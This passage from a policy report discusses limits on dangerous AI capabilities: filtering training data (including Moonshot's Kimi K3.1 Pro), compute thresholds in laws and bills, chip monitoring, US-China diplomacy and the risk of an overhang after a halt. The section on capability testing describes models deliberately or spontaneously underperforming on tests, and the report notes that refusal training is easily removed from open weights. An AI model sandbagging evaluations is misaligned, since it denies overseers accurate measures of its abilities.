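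Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a summary of a paper containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. They point out that someone who can find the document could read it without a model. This is reassuring when someone needs a single fact, but less so when a model can combine and correct material from many papers.

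The same weakness could help honest users, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers could keep the sensitive papers in a separate database and open it only to trusted researchers. With an open-weight model, anyone could supply the papers, which would restore the model's usefulness to an attacker as well as to a vaccine researcher.

### How much else a filter removes

A more precise filter would preserve more useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and the rest of biology as the neighbouring knowledge to preserve. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did.

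It also reduced medical ability more than removing whole documents did. The largest model filtered this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. For removing documents, the fraction was about one 30th. Both methods worked better as the models got larger, which is encouraging, although these models were tiny by current standards.

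Developers can also train a model to perform worse on unwanted material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring normal performance then took an attacker more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone.

None of these models was capable enough to do professional research, so nobody yet knows how much filtering would reduce a frontier model's usefulness for vaccine research. Some specialised biology models already rely on filtering. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excluded many viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), how well this protection resists tampering in such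 models was still an open question.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filters used to remove dangerous science from training data can also remove historical events and political viewpoints. Users who get a refusal at least know that a company has withheld something, but they may mistake a gap in the training data for ordinary ignorance. It would help if developers published which categories they remove and why. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed.

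### Moonshot's filtered model

In October 2026 Moonshot tried a similar approach on a far larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the later stages of training but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

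A similar version without these measures scored 90.5% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The released model scored 81.0%, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. It therefore failed twice as often, but it still did better on the test than its predecessor.

The effect was probably smaller than in the biology experiments because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model can't easily work out which mutation made a virus spread through the air if that fact isn't in any document, but it can often find a flaw in a program by reading the code carefully, which programmers also need it to do. Moonshot could have removed more of the hacking skill only by making the model worse at its main job.

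Even the modest reduction hurts defenders too. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so a model that is worse at attacks is probably somewhat worse at helping defenders.

The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is close to Hoefer's narrower standard, since it accepts dangerous abilities that other models already have. But when a closed model has classifiers, not everyone can use those abilities. An open-weight model could match a closed model without extending the frontier and still give criminals abilities they couldn't get before.

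### Weights that nobody can recall

When the US government objected to Fable, Anthropic could withdraw it within hours. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and nobody can withdraw weights once people have downloaded them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban a user, add a classifier or fix a weakness in every copy. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but users can often remove it easily. Filtering the training data is therefore unusually valuable for open-weight models, because it leaves no hidden knowledge for a user to unlock, and restoring the missing knowledge takes work.

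Honest users of open-weight models would also lose a lot from a ban. UK AISI notes that they can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and rely on it not to change. Open-weight models can be much cheaper to run, too, which helps small security teams as well as criminals. An attempt at the institute's simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it didn't get as far.

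Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so testing has to come first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network. The institutes published this on 23 July, when Moonshot was already offering the model as a service and planned to release the weights by 27 July. That plan left very little time, at most four days, to decide whether to retrain the model and then do it.

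A release rule could require developers to offer a model as a service for longer before publishing its weights. During that time, outside testers would try to restore the knowledge filtered from its training data, both by fine-tuning the model and by supplying it with documents. They would need to test it without its other safeguards, since an attacker can remove those. If they succeeded easily, the developer could filter more and retrain before publishing the weights.

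Anthropic could start with an overly strict biology filter and relax it two months later. A developer of open weights can also relax a filter, by publishing a less restricted model, but can't tighten it on copies people already have. It therefore has more reason to start strict, particularly in biology, where vaccines and other defences take a long time to prepare.

Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped US export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain them after publication. The June 2026 controls instead applied to a model whose developer could monitor its users and cut them off. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover model weights, they could prevent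 Chinese developers from publishing some models, because putting weights on the internet makes them available in every country.

Delaying publication would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer, which seems to be getting shorter. In July UK AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. During the delay, most honest users could use the hosted version. The delay would be hardest on organisations that can't send their data to an outside company, such as a hospital with confidential patient records.

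## Whether a capability cap can be measured and enforced

A government that capped AI capability would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it. It would also have to find people building one in secret, perhaps in countries that don't admit inspectors. No government has tried to do this for AI, because none has adopted a cap.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

Several enacted laws use training computation to identify the most powerful models, but none of them bans a model for exceeding the threshold. The table compares them with some bills before Congress and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

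| Law or proposal | Status | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Disclosure and incident reports, plus a published safety plan if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Duties much like California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
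| FRONTIER Act | House bill | 10²⁶ | Federal oversight, replacing some state duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | $100 million of computation and $500 million of revenue from the system | A duty to keep the system stoppable, and a federal power to stop it |
| Sanders-Casar bill | In committee | 10²⁵ | A pause, then a need for federal permission |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Proposal | 10²⁴ | A ban on new training |

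In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can add a model below it that it considers dangerous. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below its threshold by splitting training into stages.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws.

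The AI Kill Switch Act is unusual because its threshold is set in dollars. This threshold loosens over time, because $100 million buys more computation as chips get cheaper. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't have applied to that attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

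### Computation as a stand-in for danger

The best-known case for training compute thresholds is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that more compute generally produces more capable models, that developers can estimate it in advance, and that outsiders can check it against records of chips and electricity. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. They recommend compute as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine, but warn against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

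The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In one of her examples, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed an older one with 176 billion. If governments use thresholds anyway, she would prefer that they adjust them as the field changes and combine them with other measures of risk.

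These positions are closer than they look, because a filter can tolerate errors that a cap can't. If a harmless climate model crosses a reporting threshold, its developer only has to write a report, whereas a cap would keep everyone from having the model. A regulator may still be able to examine a dangerous model that falls below a reporting threshold, but a dangerous model that falls below a cap is the failure the law was meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports the EU's use of computation well, but it is much weaker support for a ban at the same threshold.

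### How fast a threshold decays

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a system that takes C₀ to train today will take C₀/gᵗ after t years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. What takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would then take 10²⁵ after:

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

A fixed cap of 10²⁵ would by then allow the systems it was meant to prevent. To keep the permitted capability constant, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. A ban threshold that started at 10²⁴ would fall to 10²², where Scher and colleagues' monitoring now begins, in a little over four years.

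The factor comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself, equal to roughly two years of average progress.

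A later analysis, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), found that most of the measured gains came from changes that help much more at large scale, above all the switch to transformers. If it is right, small models improve more slowly, and the figure of three exaggerates how soon someone with a few chips could build a dangerous model. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, which could make progress faster than either estimate, since both rely on earlier data.

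Training thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses to answer. A model can often do better by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by making many attempts and checking them. Suppose a hundredfold increase in this computation makes up for a tenfold cut in training computation. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. A hundred times as much is 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one fifty-millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. A company couldn't afford that increase for every customer, but someone could afford it for a single important question.

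Developers can also get around a compute threshold by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. A count of the computation in the new model's training run leaves out most of the computation used to build the stronger model.

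### Testing for the ability itself

Instead of capping training compute, a regulator could cap what a model is able to do and test models for those capabilities. This cap would not weaken as training becomes more efficient, because a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous whether it took 10²⁶ or 10²³ FLOP to train.

Developers have to train a model before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues want them to stop before they train a dangerous one, because once it exists, inspectors have to control every computer that might run it, as well as every large training run. But nobody can reliably predict which abilities the next run will produce. Testing the model repeatedly during training would help if its abilities rose gradually enough for the developer to notice in time to stop.

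Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, so they look hard for prompts and tools that bring out a model's best work. A cap would also give them a reason to want low scores, which they could get by testing less thoroughly or by training the model to do badly on known questions. Models might also underperform without being trained to. Even if an honest test finds that a model is below the cap, a user may later push it over by connecting it to a better tool, without any new training.

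A workable cap would probably use both measures. Developers would need permission to start training above a computation limit, and test results would determine whether they could continue. The limit would have to be low enough to leave a margin for error, which is partly why Scher and colleagues set theirs below the computation used to train models that were already public.

### Finding the chips

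Training computation is easier to police than most computing because large runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Carlsmith points out that the chip supply chain depends on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, and TSMC, which makes the chips.

Scher and colleagues propose that governments first locate existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. They would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips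 might later do much of the checking.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense given current figures. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would take two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. But if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, the limit would have to fall to five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

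To stop that decay, they would also restrict research into better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

Detecting secret research is the weakest part of the plan. A secret research group needs far less equipment than a secret data centre, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule one out would itself be frightening. He cites the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme for years while belonging to a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective means of verification. He guesses that a large coalition could use controls on chips to prevent the most dangerous systems for at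 least a few years, but that a halt of several decades might fail because of algorithmic progress.

Controls on chips can also fail. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. American export controls are much narrower than a worldwide register of chips would be, and they have the support of the country where Nvidia is based.

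A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s at half speed, it could do 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a little over two days and 10²⁶ in about three weeks. Preparing the data and refining the model would take longer, but other countries might have only months to respond. Scher and colleagues suggest that destroying the chips would extend that time to a decade or more, but it would also end the use of today's AI, so their proposal allows countries to keep the chips. Carlsmith mentions the less drastic option of building the approved data centres where other countries could easily attack them if the agreement collapsed.

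Scher and colleagues assumed in their proposal that nobody had yet trained a system able to automate much AI research. They accept that if somebody had, inspectors would need more invasive controls over how people run existing models. AI research is already partly automated, so an agreement signed in 2027 might need those controls from the start.

### Letting someone continue

A cap that governments can raise needs a body to decide when the next step is safe. Inside one country, a regulator can read a company's confidential safety case without passing it to competitors, as aviation and drug regulators do. Carlsmith thinks this is much harder between rival countries. If Chinese officials sat on an international panel that examined an American model, the United States would expect its algorithms to leak, and any secret project in China could then use them.

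The countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would then lose its advantage. They could instead agree to stop with no procedure for starting again, but then they couldn't use what they learned about safety to build a safer system. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted verification or more neutral evaluators might make a middle option possible, though nobody has demonstrated either for this purpose.

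### A race with two stable outcomes

Carlsmith argues that AI development may not be the prisoner's dilemma that opponents of a cap often describe, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Whether the country should race depends on how it values the worlds that survive. Suppose it gives a world led by itself a value of 1, a world led by its rival 0.2, a shared world 0.8, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first. These values are invented, but they turn his percentages into expected payoffs for the country:

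| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Country races | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.08)/2 = 0.29 |

The country should match its rival, because racing is better if the rival races (0.29 versus 0.08) and holding back is better if the rival holds back (0.72 versus 0.50). When both countries see the situation this way, neither gains by changing course alone, whether both are racing or both are holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a deer only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

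The result depends on how much the country values a shared world. If that value is below about 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9), racing is better whatever the other country does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The result also changes if a government doubts the danger. A leader who puts the chance of extinction at 5% whoever wins the race, and 1% if neither country races, would value racing at 0.95 and holding back at about 0.79.

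Even in a stag hunt, each country needs some confidence that the other will hold back. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least 49% likely to do the same. Inspections that gave a country a 50% chance of discovering its rival's cheating in time to rejoin the race would lower that threshold to 32%. Verification can therefore be worth having even when it misses half the violations.

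Carlsmith argues that a government which announces that its rival will never cooperate can make that prediction come true. He doesn't claim that the real incentives favour restraint.

### Washington and Beijing

Neither government supports a cap. When Amodei called for slower development in September, President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

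His administration has opposed much milder rules at home. A Republican in Utah proposed a bill requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

By Lau and colleagues' count, the incoming Democratic majorities are at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, short of the two thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

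China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's call by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". It wants "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* described his essay as a plan to contain China, with some grounds, since he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to help slow AI down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like on those terms.

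Even so, the U.S. and China agreed at their September summit to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two official announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology.

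In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. This is a loose limit on autonomy because the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

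Days before that meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on chips for China and Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. An incident channel and a dialogue could be first steps towards verification, which Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building. But a cap would require each country to let the other inspect its data centres, and neither has offered to do so.

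### A jump when the cap ends

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) raises an objection that applies even to a well-enforced halt. If governments stop large training runs but chips keep improving, developers can train much larger models as soon as the halt ends. This stored-up potential is known as an overhang. Belrose thinks the resulting jump in capability would be more dangerous than gradual progress, because researchers learn to align each model by studying one that is only slightly weaker.

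She expects the computation that a given budget buys to double every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. That would be a 16-fold increase over ten years. If research also continued to make algorithms three times more efficient each year, it would multiply this by a further factor of about 59,000.

By Aguirre's figures, the largest training run grew about sixfold a year over a decade. Counting better algorithms as well, the annual gain was roughly 19-fold. After a two-year halt that allowed research to continue, developers with the same budget would jump about 16-fold at once, which is nearly a year of ordinary progress. After a ten-year halt, they would jump nearly five years. If the halt stopped research too, ten years of better chips would produce a jump of about one year. A company that had saved money during the halt could make a larger jump in each case.

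So the objection is strong against a long halt that limits only training, and fairly weak against a short one. It also supports Scher and colleagues' decision to restrict research. Leicht observes in *Press Play To Continue* that there is little or no overhang now, because developers have been using new techniques about as soon as the available chips allowed. A halt would therefore create a problem that doesn't yet exist. Many other technologies might avoid this problem because research is what limits them. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog suggests that AI may be different, since computation would keep getting cheaper during the halt.

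Governments could raise the cap in steps instead of removing it. Belrose accepts that this would help, but she doubts politicians would follow a careful schedule and expects the decision to become a culture war issue. She also points out that the amount of computation that developers could legally use would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a halt.

She wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, and she expected researchers to learn little if they were confined to models of that level. The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for her general optimism about alignment but fit the second claim, which is close to Amodei's reason for not supporting a pause in 2023. By the same reasoning, a cap imposed now would hold alignment research back less than a cap at GPT-4's level would have.

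### Who would hold the power

Belrose also fears that an organisation strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt could become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith shares part of this worry but distinguishes national regulation from enforcement between countries. A national regulator can approve or forbid AI systems without owning any, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. There is no neutral body to do this between countries, so restraint might push governments to merge AI development into one project, or to let one country enforce the rules through military dominance. Either would put enormous power in a few hands.

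Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises data centres and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could control it. They would limit abuse by defining inspectors' powers narrowly, making their work transparent and dividing control among several countries. But their executive council would begin with only the United States and China, so other countries would have to trust those two not to use it for their own benefit.

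The longer a cap lasts, the more power its enforcers need. For two or three years, they might manage with registers of chips and inspections of large data centres, which resemble existing controls on nuclear material. After that, they would have to watch smaller groups of chips and more researchers because algorithms would have improved. Someone who worries about tyranny could therefore consistently accept a short cap and oppose a long one.

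### Countries that refuse

A cap in one country would mostly help its competitors. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The British estimate from July 2026 that the best open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity suggests that the six-month figure is still roughly right. Those models also give a country that refuses to join a good starting point, because it can download and improve them.

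Belrose predicts that some developers would respond to a partial halt by renting computers abroad, and that the least cautious researchers would move to companies in countries without a halt. Using Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, Carlsmith calculates that a project with a tenth of the leader's computation would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Both would probably take longer, because developing better algorithms also requires a lot of computation for experiments, and a halt would leave fewer people working on algorithms.

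Supporters of a cap would pressure countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues would start with export controls on chips, diplomacy and sanctions, and they think the United States and China together could persuade nearly every other country. If that failed, countries could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Belrose quotes, has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Carlsmith warns that such attacks could start a war between great powers, which might itself threaten humanity's future.

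An authoritarian state could also sign the agreement and cheat. Democracies would give up a lead they might not recover, and Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might eventually have to either trust that no covert project was close to success or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. If a rival could catch up in about two years with a tenth of the computation, leaders might face that choice long before anyone solved alignment.
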